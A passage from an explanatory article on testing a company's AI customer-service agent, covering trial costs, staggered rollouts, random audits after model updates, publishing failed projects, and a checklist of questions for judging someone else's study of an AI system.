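Managers have good reasons to hesitate over the trial. While it runs, half of the eligible customers go to staff. If the agent would have saved £14 on each of the 1,500 problems a month it could have solved for them, the company forgoes £42,000 over two months. The audits and checks would take about 880 hours at five minutes each, or £22,000 at £25 an hour. The total of £64,000 is a lot for a trial, but the agent costs £360,000 a year to run, and the company has already lost £90,000 on a chatbot.

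A smaller company with 300 suitable conversations a month would have to run the trial for 25 months to reach 3,760 per group, and no vendor will leave its model unchanged for that long. The company would do better to audit its own agent and press the vendor for results pooled across many customers, including those who left.

The objection that results go out of date is the hardest to answer, because models are improving quickly. One reply is to keep a small comparison running after the trial. A staggered rollout can leave a random 10% of customers on the staff-only route, and the company can try each model update on another 10% before everyone gets it. The company would forgo about £4,200 in savings by keeping 600 customers a month with staff. The margin of error on repeat contacts would be about 3.3 points after one month and 1.9 after three, which is precise enough to detect a large deterioration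 after an update but not a small one.

Continuous random audits can catch harm that a comparison of resolution rates would miss. Suppose auditors read 200 conversations a week. If an update introduces a fault that affects 1% of conversations, they have an 87% chance of seeing it within a week. If the fault affects 1 in 2,000, the chance is less than 10%, and finding it would take ten weeks on average. Weekly audits therefore can't replace the long clean run before launch or strict limits on what the agent can do without approval.

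Publishing failures would help other companies avoid repeating them. The broadband company could publish its full list of AI projects, including the abandoned chatbot. It has little incentive to do this alone, because competitors would benefit and it might be embarrassed in front of customers. Buyers have more leverage. A large customer could contractually require a vendor to disclose every trial of its product, with the planned outcome and the result.

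### A checklist for reading someone else's study

- Did anyone date and deposit a plan before the results came in, and is the headline outcome the one in the plan?
- Who decided that a case had succeeded, and how long did they wait before deciding?
- What is the rate a share of, and how many cases does the percentage represent?
- Does the study include projects that people stopped, or only those still running?
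- What was the AI competing with?
- Does the effect cover everyone who received the offer, or only those who used the system?
- How many people or tasks dropped out of each group, and would the conclusion survive if the missing cases had gone badly?
- Did someone check a random sample of the successes by hand?
- In how many sessions did anyone look for misbehaviour, and how much would their method miss? If the study doesn't mention misbehaviour, probably nobody looked.
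- Which model did the study test, when, and what has the vendor changed since?
- Who paid for the study, and could anyone have blocked it or cut the evidence?
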